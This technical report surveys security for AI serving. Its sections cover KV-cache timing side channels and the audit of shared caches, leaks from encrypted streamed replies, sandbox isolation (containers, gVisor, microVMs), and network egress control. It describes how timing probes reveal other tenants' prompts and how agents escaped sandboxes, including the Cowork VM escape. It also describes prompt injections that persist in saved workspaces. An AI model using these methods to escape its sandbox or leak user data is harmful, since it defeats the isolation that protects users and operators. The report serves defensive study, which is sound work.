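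Earlier software that tracked data on GPUs slowed programs by a factor of 2.5 to 5.7 because it followed every instruction. GIFT's monitor keeps one record for each stretch of memory with a single owner. For a batch of 32 rows with 5,120 numbers each, that means 32 records instead of 163,840. GIFT also uses rules, worked out in advance and partly by hand, for how data moves through 29 families of GPU operations. The monitor applies these rules on the CPU while the GPU is busy with earlier work.

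GIFT reduced the number of requests a fully loaded server could process by up to 4.1 per cent on vLLM and 2.3 per cent on DistServe, another serving system. GIFT-CC, a version that adds confidential computing to protect the data from the provider's own operating system, reduced it by up to 6.7 per cent. The loss rose to 10.7 per cent with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the larger one to check. Most of GIFT-CC's loss came from the confidential computing hardware, since GIFT-CC was at most 2.1 per cent slower than an unmodified system on the same hardware. A provider with 1,000 busy GPUs would have to buy about 43 more to make up for a loss of 4.1 per cent, and about 120 more for a loss of 10.7 per cent.

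The design does not cover denial of service, in which someone overloads the server, or guarantee that answers are correct. It would probably also miss some hardware faults of the kind Wang and colleagues studied, because the monitor checks its own copy of the block table and the GPU may use a different one. Side channels, which leak information through something observable such as response time, are also outside its scope, and the KV cache creates an important one.

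### How a fast answer can reveal someone else's text

Many requests begin with text the server has already processed. Each new message in a conversation is sent with all the earlier ones, and an app may include the same long developer instructions in every user's requests. With prefix caching, the engine keeps the KV cache of earlier requests for a while and reuses it when a new request starts with the same text.

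To find a match, the engine computes a fingerprint of each block from the block's tokens and the previous block's fingerprint. It then reuses the blocks before the first one that differs. If two prompts differ at the fifth token, the engine can't reuse any blocks, even if the next 2,000 tokens are identical.

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the effect with a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU. For an opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token of the reply took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. For 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. The same pattern appeared on a laptop with a smaller model and different serving software, so the difference comes from prefix caching in general and is not specific to vLLM.

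If all customers share one cache, any of them can observe this difference. Suppose Ben sends a text for the first time and the reply starts unusually fast. He can infer that somebody else recently sent a text with the same opening. He cannot tell who sent it, and he can only confirm text he had already guessed.

How much harm this does depends on how easily someone can guess the text. In vLLM's current design, a match covers at least one full block of 16 tokens. Addagada calculates that 16 unknown tokens allow about 10<sup>83</sup> combinations, so nobody can recover free text by trying them all. But many business prompts are forms in which only one field changes, such as an account number. An eight-digit number has 100 million possible values, and checking whether one customer's number is in the cache takes a single request. Someone could learn that a clinic or bank had just handled a certain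 person's case, even without recovering the conversation.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) examines when the difference in waiting time is large enough to notice. The difference grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, because a match then saves more work. It shrinks on faster GPUs, and also when the server is busy, since waiting times then vary more. The paper also reports that an automatic detector found personal information in 19 to 27 per cent of prompts from three collections of chats. When those details were hidden, a language model could fill them in for 23 to 53 per cent of those prompts. The second range measures how predictable the details were, not how many an outsider could obtain from a real service.

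### The audit of commercial services

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers for shared caches in September and early October 2024. The researchers sent prompts of random letters, about 5,000 tokens long, so that a match with a stranger's prompt was practically impossible. For each test they collected 250 response times for new prompts and 250 for prompts whose opening they had already sent from one of their own accounts. If the second group was faster by more than chance could explain, the provider was reusing cached text. By changing which accounts sent the earlier and later prompts, they could tell whether the cache served one user, one organisation or everyone.

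Tests detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and 7 of those shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did so for a model that converts text into numbers for search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

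The researchers set a very strict threshold for significance, so false alarms are unlikely. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the test can miss caching. DeepSeek's service reported reusing cached text, but the researchers could not detect this from its response times. The audit also covered only one or two models from each provider.

Gu and colleagues told the affected providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, including ending the sharing between organisations and correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its search model before the paper appeared. The researchers also tried to reconstruct unknown prompts piece by piece, but failed because they could not reliably detect one additional matching token. They warned that prompts built from known templates might be easier to recover.

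### Choosing who shares a cache

Providers now limit who can share cached text. According to the documentation summarised by Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace and Google's Vertex AI by project. Anthropic previously separated them by organisation, a larger unit that contains workspaces. OpenAI also warns customers in its documentation that response times can be observable. vLLM does not separate caches by default, but an operator can turn separation on.

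To separate caches, the engine adds a secret value, called a salt, when it computes the fingerprint of the first block. Each later fingerprint depends on the one before, so the fingerprints of two tenants with different salts never match, even if they send identical text. Addagada measured about 1.3 microseconds of extra computation per request. The main drawback is that the provider can't reuse cached work between tenants with different salts.

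Suppose an app begins every prompt with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. Its 10,000 users belong to 100 organisations of 100 people each, and each user sends one request before the cached copies expire.

| Who shares a cache | Copies | Tokens to process for the opening | Who could detect that somebody else sent a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 2,000 | Any user |
| Members of one organisation | 100 | 200,000 | Other members |
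| Nobody | 10,000 | 20 million | No other user |

Addagada's timings for an opening of about this length suggest that separate caches would delay each person's first reply by about 0.12 seconds. For 10,000 people, that is nearly 20 minutes of processing on one GPU. Memory may be a bigger problem. At 400 kilobytes per token, one copy of the opening needs 0.8 gigabytes and 10,000 copies need 8 terabytes, about 100 times the memory of the A100 GPU in Addagada's test. Newer models often store less per token, but the number of copies still grows with the number of people. The server would have to delete many copies before the people they belong to returned.

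Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user and expect to keep many of the benefits of caching, because different users rarely send the same long opening. Pennas and colleagues consider the loss of sharing between users more serious and cite research in which up to 30 per cent of requests shared an opening with another user's. Both can be right, because a person in a long conversation mostly reuses their own text, while an app with long fixed instructions benefits from sharing across users.

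Separation by organisation, in the middle row, removes 99 per cent of the extra processing in this example. It assumes that everyone in an organisation is allowed to know what the others are working on. That assumption fails if the personnel department asks the model about a planned dismissal and the employee concerned uses the same cache. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company concerned about this could create separate organisations for different groups of employees.

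If a company serves all its customers through one account, customers who are strangers to one another may also share a cache, even though the provider's rule works as documented. Sun and Xiao observed resellers in production that merged their clients' identities this way. They recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another, which requires the company to tell the provider what those groups are.

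Addagada proposes keeping more of the savings by having the engine add the salt only at the first block that can contain private text, so that all users share the fixed instructions. For an opening of 2,000 shared and 119 private tokens, this should retain about 93 per cent of the time saved, though the figure is an extrapolation because current engines do not offer the feature. The scheme would also require someone to place the boundary correctly, and it would not protect confidential instructions.

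The leakage figures in Addagada's paper also need careful reading. Three known attacks succeeded in 100 per cent of simulated cases without protection and in none with salting, but the simulation's design guaranteed both results. The reason to expect salting to work is that fingerprints cannot match without the same secret. The results for a partial remedy, clearing the cache at the end of each session, are more informative. One of the attacks still succeeded in 19.5 per cent of simulated cases and another in 9.8 per cent.

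Salting does not work when a service stores finished answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. This kind of cache compares meanings instead of exact fingerprints, so the operator has to keep a separate search index for each tenant.

### Attempts to share without leaking

CacheSolidarity, the system by Pennas and colleagues, lets users share cached text until the sharing looks suspicious. It records which user created each cached block and flags the block when a second user reuses it. Other users can still reuse the text up to that point, but not the owner's text beyond it. If several people send the same form with different names, they share the cached form, and the system keeps the names separate after the first reuse.

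In tests on vLLM with ten simulated users and real prompts, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70 per cent more cached text than a system with separate caches for each user, and its response times were up to 30 per cent lower. Its performance stayed within 5 to 10 per cent of full sharing, and it added 0.007 milliseconds of processing per request.

It protected about 96 per cent of the prompts that contained private information. In the rest, either the secret was in the first block, where the system has no earlier block to flag, or an attacker guessed it on the first try. The researchers write that anyone who needs absolute security should use full isolation.

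Sun and Xiao found a more basic problem with defences of this type. When a server skips work for one request, every request waiting behind it starts sooner. A user can therefore detect the saving from the timing of other requests, even if the provider delays the reply that used the cache. Sun and Xiao measured this leak with an "advantage", which is how often a test reports that a cached text is cached, minus how often it reports that an uncached text is cached. A perfect test scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.

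On a single vLLM server handling recorded traffic at up to half its capacity, an attacker's advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. CacheSolidarity's flags created a new leak, which gave an attacker an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. Random delays helped only when they were at least about ten times as long as the time the cache saved, so users lost the benefit of the cache.

These results also make one of CacheSolidarity's optimisations less safe. It can switch its protection off when the response times for cached and new text overlap, assuming that nobody can then tell them apart. Sun and Xiao detected cached text under those conditions, because the saving remained visible in the other requests. An administrator can avoid this particular risk by leaving the protection on.

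Sun and Xiao tested only whether a known text was in the cache and did not reconstruct unknown ones. They used their own servers, and the method became less reliable when several servers divided the traffic or when a busy server deleted cached text early. False matches can also outnumber correct ones when few of the tested texts are in the cache. The researchers put the false-match rate below 0.61 per cent, but someone who tested 1,000 names, only one of which was in the cache, could still get about six false matches along with the correct one.

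Sun and Xiao also prove that whenever customers get faster replies because strangers have sent the same text, the speed reveals information about those strangers. A provider could hide the saving completely only by delaying every reply until the time it would have appeared without the shared text. The provider would still save some computation, but its customers would not get faster replies. This is a strong argument for separate caches wherever the text is private.

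### Leaks from encrypted replies

A reply can also leak information after it leaves the server. Chat services usually stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words from anyone watching the connection, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi network, but it does not hide each piece's size or arrival time. The observer does not need an account with the service, and separate caches do not prevent this leak.

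If the server sends one token at a time, the size of each encrypted packet can reveal the token's length in characters. The lengths 4, 4, 3, 8 fit "Your test was positive", but also many other sentences. Since models write in predictable ways, another model can rank the possibilities. Wang and colleagues report that Weiss and others used this method to reconstruct text from encrypted replies, though Gu and colleagues note that the recovery was partial.

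To prevent this, a provider can add random characters to make all the packets equally long, but this means sending more data. It can also send several tokens together, which hides their individual lengths but makes the text appear in bursts. Neither measure hides the approximate length of the whole answer.

Timing is harder to hide. With speculative decoding, the small model's draft is often right when the text is predictable, so several tokens arrive almost at once, while difficult passages arrive more slowly. Gu and colleagues cite two studies that used these delays to learn about the replies. In one, Carlini and Nasr propose making the timing constant, but a steady pace has to be slow enough for the difficult passages. Pennas and colleagues object that this delays every user's reply, even those with nothing sensitive in them.

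## Sandboxes for the code a model runs

A model server only produces text, but answering the shop manager's question requires adding up thousands of spreadsheet rows. Doing that by predicting the next word would be slow and unreliable, so the model writes a short program that totals the sales and lists the products whose sales fell. Developers train models to do this. Bhardwaj describes a process in which the training software runs the code a model writes for a task and a grader checks the answer, so the model learns when to use code and how to write code that works.

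The provider cannot assume that the code a model runs is harmless, so it confines the code to a sandbox. Sandbox designs differ mainly in what the code would have to defeat to reach the host, the machine that also runs other tenants' programs.

### Ordinary processes

The simplest service would start the program as an ordinary process, the way a laptop starts an application. A process can calculate and use its own memory freely. To open a file or send data, it has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a request called a system call. The processor enforces this restriction by running the kernel at a privileged level and programs at a less privileged one.

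Linux has about 340 system calls, backed by tens of millions of lines of code, according to shayon's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026). A flaw in any of this code that a program can reach may let the program take control of the kernel, and with it the whole machine.

Often the program would not even need to exploit a flaw, because an ordinary process can read every file that its user account can read, including other tenants' spreadsheets if the service runs everyone's code under one account. It can also occupy all the processors and slow the machine for everyone. But an ordinary process starts almost immediately, runs at full speed and can use a GPU directly.

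### Containers

A container consists of ordinary processes that the kernel restricts in three ways:

- Namespaces limit what the processes can see. Linux has eight kinds, which give a container its own list of processes, its own view of the files, its own network connections and so on.
- Control groups limit how much processor time and memory the container can use, so a program that starts processes in an endless loop cannot bring down the machine.
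- System-call filters, a Linux feature called seccomp, refuse certain requests to the kernel. Docker, a widely used container program, refuses 40 to 50 calls by default.

The permitted calls still go to the host's kernel, which every container on the machine shares. A single flaw in the kernel code that handles them, or in the software that sets up the container, can be enough for an escape. In 2024, researchers found that runc, the standard program for starting containers, left open a link to the host's files when it handed over control. Programs in the container could follow the link even though the namespaces were working correctly. Shayon lists three more runc flaws from 2025.

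A program may also harm other tenants without escaping its sandbox. Daytona (2026), a sandbox provider, examined a Linux flaw that let a program corrupt the kernel's in-memory copies of files. On shared machines, the corrupted copies could appear in other tenants' sandboxes. Daytona confirmed the problem on its own infrastructure before fixing it and did not observe any escape to the host.

A stricter filter would expose less of the kernel, but Bhardwaj points out that a provider often does not know beforehand which system calls a user's program will make. If the filter blocks too many, harmless programs fail. Containers have little more overhead than ordinary processes, and they can use the GPU directly.

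### gVisor

gVisor, which Google released as open-source software in 2018, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host. The substitute, called the Sentry, is itself an ordinary process with restricted rights. When the manager's program opens the spreadsheet, this happens:

1. The program makes a system call to open the file.
2. gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry, which does the work that the host's kernel would normally do.
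3. The Sentry does not open host files directly, so it asks a second process, the Gofer, for the spreadsheet.
4. The Gofer supplies the file, and the Sentry returns the result to the program.

According to Shayon, the Sentry reimplements about 200 system calls. To do its own work, it makes only about 70 different calls to the host. Its developers wrote it in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel flaws.

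An attacker therefore needs one flaw to take control of the Sentry or the Gofer, and then a second to break through to the host with the few calls still available. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) describes a flaw in Linux's network code that allowed escapes from ordinary containers. gVisor has its own network code, so the malicious traffic never reached the host's kernel. If the Sentry had contained the same flaw, the attacker would have controlled only the Sentry.

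gVisor has also had flaws of its own. In one that NVD's *CVE-2025-2713 Detail* describes, a gVisor component started with excessive permissions, which let unprivileged users read restricted files. Bhardwaj expects chains of two flaws to become more common as AI models get better at finding and combining them.

Going through the Sentry slows programs that read and write many files, but a sandbox starts quickly. *GKE Sandbox*, Google Cloud's documentation for a service that offers both gVisor and microVMs, gives a start time of less than 200 milliseconds and a low base memory use. gVisor supports certain GPU models but does not protect against every flaw in the GPU maker's driver. Google Cloud also warns against letting sandboxes take turns on one GPU, because the GPU does not fully separate them.

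Compatibility is harder to judge, since a program may depend on some detail of Linux that gVisor reproduces wrongly or not at all. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, report the largest test. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train models on programming tasks. Its engineers ran 74,379 test cases in both ordinary containers and gVisor:

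| Environment | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary container | 86.78% |
| gVisor before the fixes | 85.18% |
| gVisor after the fixes | 86.91% |

The fixes closed a gap of about 1,200 cases. gVisor's final lead is too small to mean much, because some tests pass or fail at random. The total also doesn't show how results differ between types of work. Two of 89 terminal tasks still failed in gVisor, though all 89 passed in ordinary containers.

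A compatibility fault can completely break one program and leave thousands of others unaffected. For example, gVisor handled one system call slightly differently from Linux, which made a common terminal program use 96.6 per cent of a processor core while idle. In another case, a task failed because two parts of a build program sometimes interfered with each other. The fault was in the build program, since the task also failed in 5 of 7 runs in an ordinary container, but gVisor's slower system calls made the interference more likely.

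Tencent's results are good evidence that gVisor can run most software at scale. They do not show whether it withstands attackers, because the test cases were programming tasks.

### MicroVMs

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor separates this guest kernel from the host's, so a program that takes over the guest kernel has full control inside the microVM but no rights on the host. On the host, a program called a virtual machine monitor simulates the guest's disk and network card. The "micro" refers to this monitor, which simulates fewer devices, starts faster and uses less memory than older monitors.

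To reach the host, an attacker usually has to take over the guest kernel and then find a flaw in the monitor, the processor or KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that manages virtual machines. Some systems add another barrier. For example, Amazon's monitor, Firecracker, comes with a program called the jailer, which limits what the monitor can do if an attacker takes it over.

Flaws in KVM, in Firecracker and in the jailer came to light in 2026:

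- Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports a flaw in KVM that let an untrusted virtual machine take full control of the host.
- AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reports a flaw in Firecracker that might have let someone with administrator rights in the guest crash the monitor or run code on the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* adds that running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel.
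- AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) concerns the jailer itself, which someone could misuse to overwrite files on the host.

An attacker could still escape a microVM, but would need a flaw in KVM or the monitor, which have much less code to search than the whole Linux kernel. A kernel flaw that would be enough to escape a container gives the attacker control of only the guest's kernel in a microVM, and the attacker still has to get out of the virtual machine.

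The hardware boundary adds overhead to microVMs. Google Cloud reports that each sandbox takes one to two seconds to start and has a fixed overhead of a quarter of a processor core and 130 mebibytes of memory. Shayon writes that microVMs start in milliseconds. Google's figure is for one particular combination of software, so other services may be faster. Memory is also less flexible, because the host has to request that each guest release what it no longer needs. Google's microVMs cannot use GPUs. Bhardwaj says direct GPU access is possible, but only for one sandbox at a time.

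Here are the four designs side by side, with Google Cloud's figures for gVisor and microVMs:

| Design | What a program needs to reach the host | Start time | Extra resources | Compatibility | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Often only the rights of its user account | Almost none | None | Full | Direct |
| Container | One flaw in the host's kernel or the container software | Very short | Very little | Full, except for refused calls | Direct |
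| gVisor | A flaw in gVisor, then a way past its limits on the host | Under 200 ms | Varies with use | Most programs | Some models |
| MicroVM | Usually control of the guest kernel, then a flaw in the monitor or KVM | 1 to 2 seconds | 130 MiB and a quarter of a core | Full Linux kernel | None |

Programs in separate sandboxes may also share a processor core and learn about each other through side channels. For gVisor, Google Cloud uses a Linux feature that prevents programs from different sandboxes from running on the same core at the same time.

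### From warm pool to deletion

The manager would notice a two-second delay each time the model ran code, so providers prepare sandboxes in advance. One method is to keep a warm pool, a group of sandboxes that are already started but idle. The service assigns one to the manager and starts a replacement. This is fast but wastes memory and processor time on sandboxes nobody is using.

Another method is to start one sandbox, install the usual software and save the entire contents of its memory as a snapshot. Each new sandbox starts as a copy of that snapshot, which Bhardwaj says takes milliseconds. Providers can combine the two methods by keeping a small pool and filling it from a snapshot when demand rises.

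gVisor can also save and restore a running sandbox. The gVisor project reported in November 2026 that restoring one with 2 gibibytes of memory took 939 milliseconds from a slow disk, down from 5,106 in earlier versions. If the host already had the snapshot in memory, the time fell from 651 to 71 milliseconds.

A snapshot that many tenants start from must not contain any tenant's data. Sandboxes started from the same snapshot also begin with identical secrets and random-number generator state, so the service has to replace both in each sandbox, or two tenants could generate the same key.

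During the session, the model works in the sandbox and the service may save its disk. Copying the whole disk each time would be slow, so Bhardwaj recommends saving only the changes:

1. Every sandbox starts from the same base disk and records its changes in a separate layer.
2. When the service saves a snapshot, it identifies the parts of the disk that have changed since the last one, compresses them and uploads them.
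3. The service receives an identifier for the snapshot.
4. To restore the sandbox, a machine downloads the layers in order and applies them to the base disk.

Suppose a sandbox has a 4-gigabyte disk and changes 50 megabytes of it between saves. Saving the full disk a hundred times would take 400 gigabytes, while saving just the changes would take 5 gigabytes, plus the base disk that all users share.

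In Bhardwaj's design, the service gets the identifier before the upload finishes, so the model doesn't have to wait. If the machine fails during the upload, the latest work may be lost. The service must also check who owns a snapshot before restoring it, just as it checks the owner of a stored conversation.

Saved disks let an agent continue a task after a machine fails. Bhardwaj has had an agent work on one task for three days, and without saved disks, one hardware fault could have wiped out all its progress. An agent can also return to an earlier snapshot and try a different solution.

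But saving a disk also saves any damage to it, including malicious files that a disposable sandbox would delete when the session ends. Anthropic warns that if an attacker's instructions get into a saved workspace or memory file, the agent loads them again each time it starts. Deleted data can also survive in earlier snapshots. If the manager deletes the spreadsheet after the first snapshot, the later layers record the deletion, but the first still contains the file. To remove it completely, the provider has to delete or rewrite every layer that contains it, including copies cached on individual machines.

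### What runs behind Claude and ChatGPT

The per-session containers behind Claude's chat product use gVisor. Before launch, Anthropic's engineers concentrated on the parts they had to build or configure around gVisor, such as the network, the logins between internal services and the software that assigns sandboxes to machines. They reasoned that these parts, unlike gVisor and the system-call filters, had not already withstood years of attacks.

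Anthropic uses a stronger boundary for longer programming tasks. According to its documentation, each Claude Code cloud session runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. A session may hold a company's entire source code, and it may run for hours, so a slower start matters less.

OpenAI has published less about ChatGPT's sandbox. In *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, Willison found the company's rules for rewarding reports of security flaws more useful than its official documentation. OpenAI explained in them how to tell that a program was still inside the sandbox, so that researchers wouldn't report ordinary code execution as an escape. One sign was a Linux version dated 2016.

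pncnmnp (2026), in *Tearing into ChatGPT's container environment*, investigated further by asking ChatGPT to run commands and small test programs on a paid plan. The startup messages came from gVisor, and the processor identified Microsoft's virtualization software underneath, which suggests that OpenAI ran gVisor inside virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. These are one user's findings from June 2026, and OpenAI may use other arrangements elsewhere or have changed this one since.

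The sandbox reported 56 processor cores, but a test program got no faster when it used more than about four, so OpenAI probably limits each user's share. The memory limit was 4 gibibytes. When a test program tried to use it all, the sandbox crashed at around 3.5 gigabytes and lost all its files. Both limits protect other users when one person's program demands too much. Keeping the only copy of a file in a sandbox without saved snapshots is risky, because a crash can delete it.

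### The sandbox in Claude Code

When Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, the sandbox protects the user's files and passwords from the agent, since there are no other tenants to protect. Anthropic uses restrictions built into the operating system, applied through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a command can read files but change them only inside the project folder, and it cannot use the network. These restrictions start much faster than a virtual machine and also apply to any programs the command starts.

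Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the file limits and the network limits depend on each other. If a program could use the network freely, it could send out any password it could read. If it could change any file, it could alter the system to get around the network limit.

In the same article, Anthropic claimed that a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated", but it now states in its documentation that a sandbox reduces the damage without eliminating the risk. The built-in sandbox covers only the commands that Claude runs. Claude Code's own file tools, local connectors and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) work outside it. Users can instead run the whole program in a separate sandbox, container or virtual machine, and Anthropic tells them to do so before switching off all permission prompts.

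Even then, a session can affect later ones by changing settings. If Claude can write to Claude Code's configuration files, it can add a hook that runs without a sandbox the next time the user starts the program. Anthropic's separate sandbox blocks some of these files automatically and leaves others for the user to block. On Linux, it lists the files to block only once, at the start, so it misses copies that the session creates later.

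### The virtual machine in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Its users are less likely than programmers to recognise a dangerous command, so Anthropic chose a boundary that does not rely on their judgement. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, and login details stayed outside that machine. Users chose which folders the virtual machine could reach and whether Claude could only read the files, edit them without deleting any, or both edit and delete them.

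At first, the virtual machine also contained the agent loop, the program that sends text to the model and acts on its replies. No part of Cowork outside the machine could lift the restrictions, so neither a malicious instruction nor a careless click could remove them. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all and Claude could not help fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside.

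Anthropic says moving the agent loop outside the virtual machine had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network available to the code. Those limits now depend on the agent loop sending every command to the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved local connectors outside, because some have to work with other programs on the computer. They now run like any other installed software, and the virtual machine no longer limits what they can do.

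In its May 2026 account, Anthropic wrote that nothing on the computer was visible from inside the virtual machine except the chosen workspace and a settings folder. In July, security researchers at Accomplish AI found that this was not true for the virtual machine's administrator account on Macs. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), Cowork had connected the computer's entire disk to the virtual machine, with permission to change files, and relied on the guest kernel to hide the disk from ordinary accounts.

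The guest kernel had a flaw that let an ordinary account gain administrator rights. In the researchers' test, the agent then read and changed files far outside the chosen folder without a permission prompt. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that these files could include cloud passwords and keys for logging in to other computers. The researchers estimate that about 500,000 Mac users were running Cowork locally and could have been exposed.

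Anthropic closed the report as informative and did not issue a fix. Newer versions of Cowork avoid the problem by running code in the cloud by default, but according to The Hacker News, users who choose local sessions are still exposed. Updating the guest kernel would close only this route, because the next kernel flaw would expose the disk again. If Cowork connected only the folders the user had chosen, an attacker with full control of the virtual machine could reach only those folders.

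Researchers have found other weaknesses in the virtual machine:

- Cowork did not check whether anyone had altered the virtual machine's disk image before starting it. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* explains that a malicious program already on the Mac could make a change that survived from one session to the next.
- On Windows, a program could gain administrator rights inside the virtual machine and remove its network restrictions, as SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic does not regard this as a security issue, because an attacker must already be able to run programs on the computer.

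Anthropic's objection has some force, since malware on a computer can usually read the user's files without Cowork's help. But these weaknesses could let malware hide from an employer's security team. Many companies install software that monitors the programs on employees' computers for suspicious behaviour. The virtual machine that confines Claude also blocks this software, which can detect the machine only as a single process and can't monitor what runs inside it.

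Anthropic's partial remedy is to let administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards. These logs can help explain an incident, but security software cannot use them to stop one in progress. A company that has to monitor every computer live may therefore prefer a weaker sandbox it can inspect, or keep Cowork off machines with sensitive data.

### Should a provider start with microVMs?

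Bhardwaj advises anyone building a sandbox service to use microVMs from the start. In his experience, teams try containers, then gVisor, and eventually want virtual machines because users expect a complete Linux computer. He argues that engineers can speed up a slow system later, for example with warm pools, but that a company may never regain trust after a data leak.

His evidence is a comparison of the designs and his years of work on them at Google and OpenAI. He gives no failure rates or test results comparing the designs. Evidence that ChatGPT used gVisor in June 2026 suggests that even his employer had not moved all its products to microVMs.

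Anthropic draws a different lesson from its three products. By its account, gVisor and the other standard components held, and the parts it added itself failed. In Cowork, a network filter written by Anthropic let files out through a permitted destination. Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project, and researchers reported three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026.

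These are real failures, so they are better evidence than a comparison of designs. But Anthropic can report only the failures that it or outside researchers noticed, and a skilled attacker who escaped from gVisor might leave few traces. Anthropic also does not say how often anyone attacked gVisor or the virtual machines.

The Cowork flaw of July 2026 partly supports both positions. Apple's virtualization software was not breached, and the damage came from Anthropic's decision to share the whole disk with the virtual machine. But a standard component, the virtual machine's Linux kernel, also failed, even though each session had a system-call filter. Bhardwaj assumes that the guest kernel will sometimes fail and relies on the hardware boundary to protect the host. In Cowork, the shared disk gave the agent a way around that boundary.

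Bhardwaj ranks the barriers by how hard they are to break, while Anthropic reports where its systems have broken. A provider that already uses gVisor would probably gain more from checking its shared folders, network filters and permissions than from replacing gVisor. Switching to a different sandbox can also open new gaps. On Google's service, gVisor sandboxes cannot reach the machine's internal configuration data, but microVMs can unless the customer adds a network rule.

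The case for microVMs is stronger for a new service, if the programs do not need GPUs. Google's figures imply that a microVM would add about 3 per cent to the memory and 6 per cent to the processor capacity of a sandbox the size of ChatGPT's. pncnmnp roughly estimates that ChatGPT's paying users have up to 10,000 sandboxes open at once, for which microVMs would add about 2,500 cores and 1.4 terabytes of memory in total. For small programs that need only 130 mebibytes, a microVM would double the memory required.

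A provider can also limit the damage by choosing which tenants share a kernel. If 100 tenants have gVisor sandboxes in the same virtual machine, an escape from one sandbox can expose all 100 tenants. If each tenant has a separate virtual machine with gVisor inside it, the same escape exposes only one tenant, and an attacker would need another flaw to reach the others. ChatGPT's sandboxes appeared to run inside virtual machines, but the user's tests could not show how many people shared each one.

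## Network access and credentials

A sandbox that fully protects the host can still leak the shop manager's spreadsheet. The model needs the spreadsheet inside the sandbox to analyse it, and a program that can read the file and contact an outside server can send it there without escaping the sandbox. Providers therefore add egress control, which limits the outside destinations a program may contact.

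Network limits depend on file limits. If a sandboxed command could change any file, it could add code to one that the computer runs at startup, and that code would later run outside the sandbox with full network access. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code blocks changes to such files even inside the project folder.

Network limits also have to cover every route by which data can leave. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, covers only the commands Claude runs. The tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, so text that a command has read could still leave through that tool.

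### The route of an outbound request

A program normally looks up a server's numerical address and connects to it directly. In Claude Code's sandbox it can do neither, and has to use a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. Suppose the manager wants current prices from a supplier whose server requires a secret key, and has turned on an optional feature that hides the key from the sandbox. The request then goes as follows:

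1. The program asks the proxy to connect to the supplier's server, which it identifies by name. It puts a placeholder where the key belongs.
2. The proxy compares the name with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses the connection or waits for a decision, depending on the settings.
3. The proxy looks up the numerical address. It refuses to connect if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the user's own machine.
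4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request.
5. The supplier's server replies, and the proxy passes the reply back to the program.

The name lookup happens outside the sandbox because a lookup sends the name to other servers, and a program could hide data in that name. The check on local addresses protects services that accept any request from the same machine. On cloud machines, one of these services provides configuration data that can include credentials. Earlier versions of the proxy lacked this check and connected to whatever address a permitted name resolved to.

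The proxy has to decrypt the request to insert the key in step 4. By default, it does not decrypt traffic and can read only the server name, which the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to disguise its real destination. If the proxy decrypts traffic, it can check requests more closely, but it can also read everything that passes through it, including passwords. Anthropic's own decryption setting is experimental and only inserts credentials, so a company that wants to inspect the contents of the traffic has to supply its own proxy.

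Some software, including most database programs, ignores the proxy and so can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to a permitted server. The documented workaround is to run these programs outside the sandbox, where its file and network limits don't apply.

Replies to network requests also need checking, since they may contain malware or hidden instructions. In Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic can have a small, fast model inspect what tools return before the text enters the main model's context. Anthropic prefers this to checking the logs later, because once hidden instructions have led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a record of a successful, authorised request.

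### How much access to allow

The safest setting is no network access, but then the model can't install a missing software library or fetch a supplier's prices. Providers offer several levels between no access and full access. One allows access only to a package mirror, a copy of public software libraries that programs can download from.

| Network access | What it permits | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
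|---|---|---|---|
| None | Work on files already in the sandbox | Direct uploads and downloads | Data can leave through tools outside the sandbox |
| Package mirrors only | Installing software libraries | Uploads, if the mirror accepts only downloads | A library may contain malicious code |
| Allowlist | Use of chosen services | Contact with all other servers | A program can misuse any function of a chosen service |
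| Open | Contact with any server | Very little | Any readable file can go anywhere |

A mirror is a server that many sandboxes can reach, so it needs its own protection. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 involved a shared package service.

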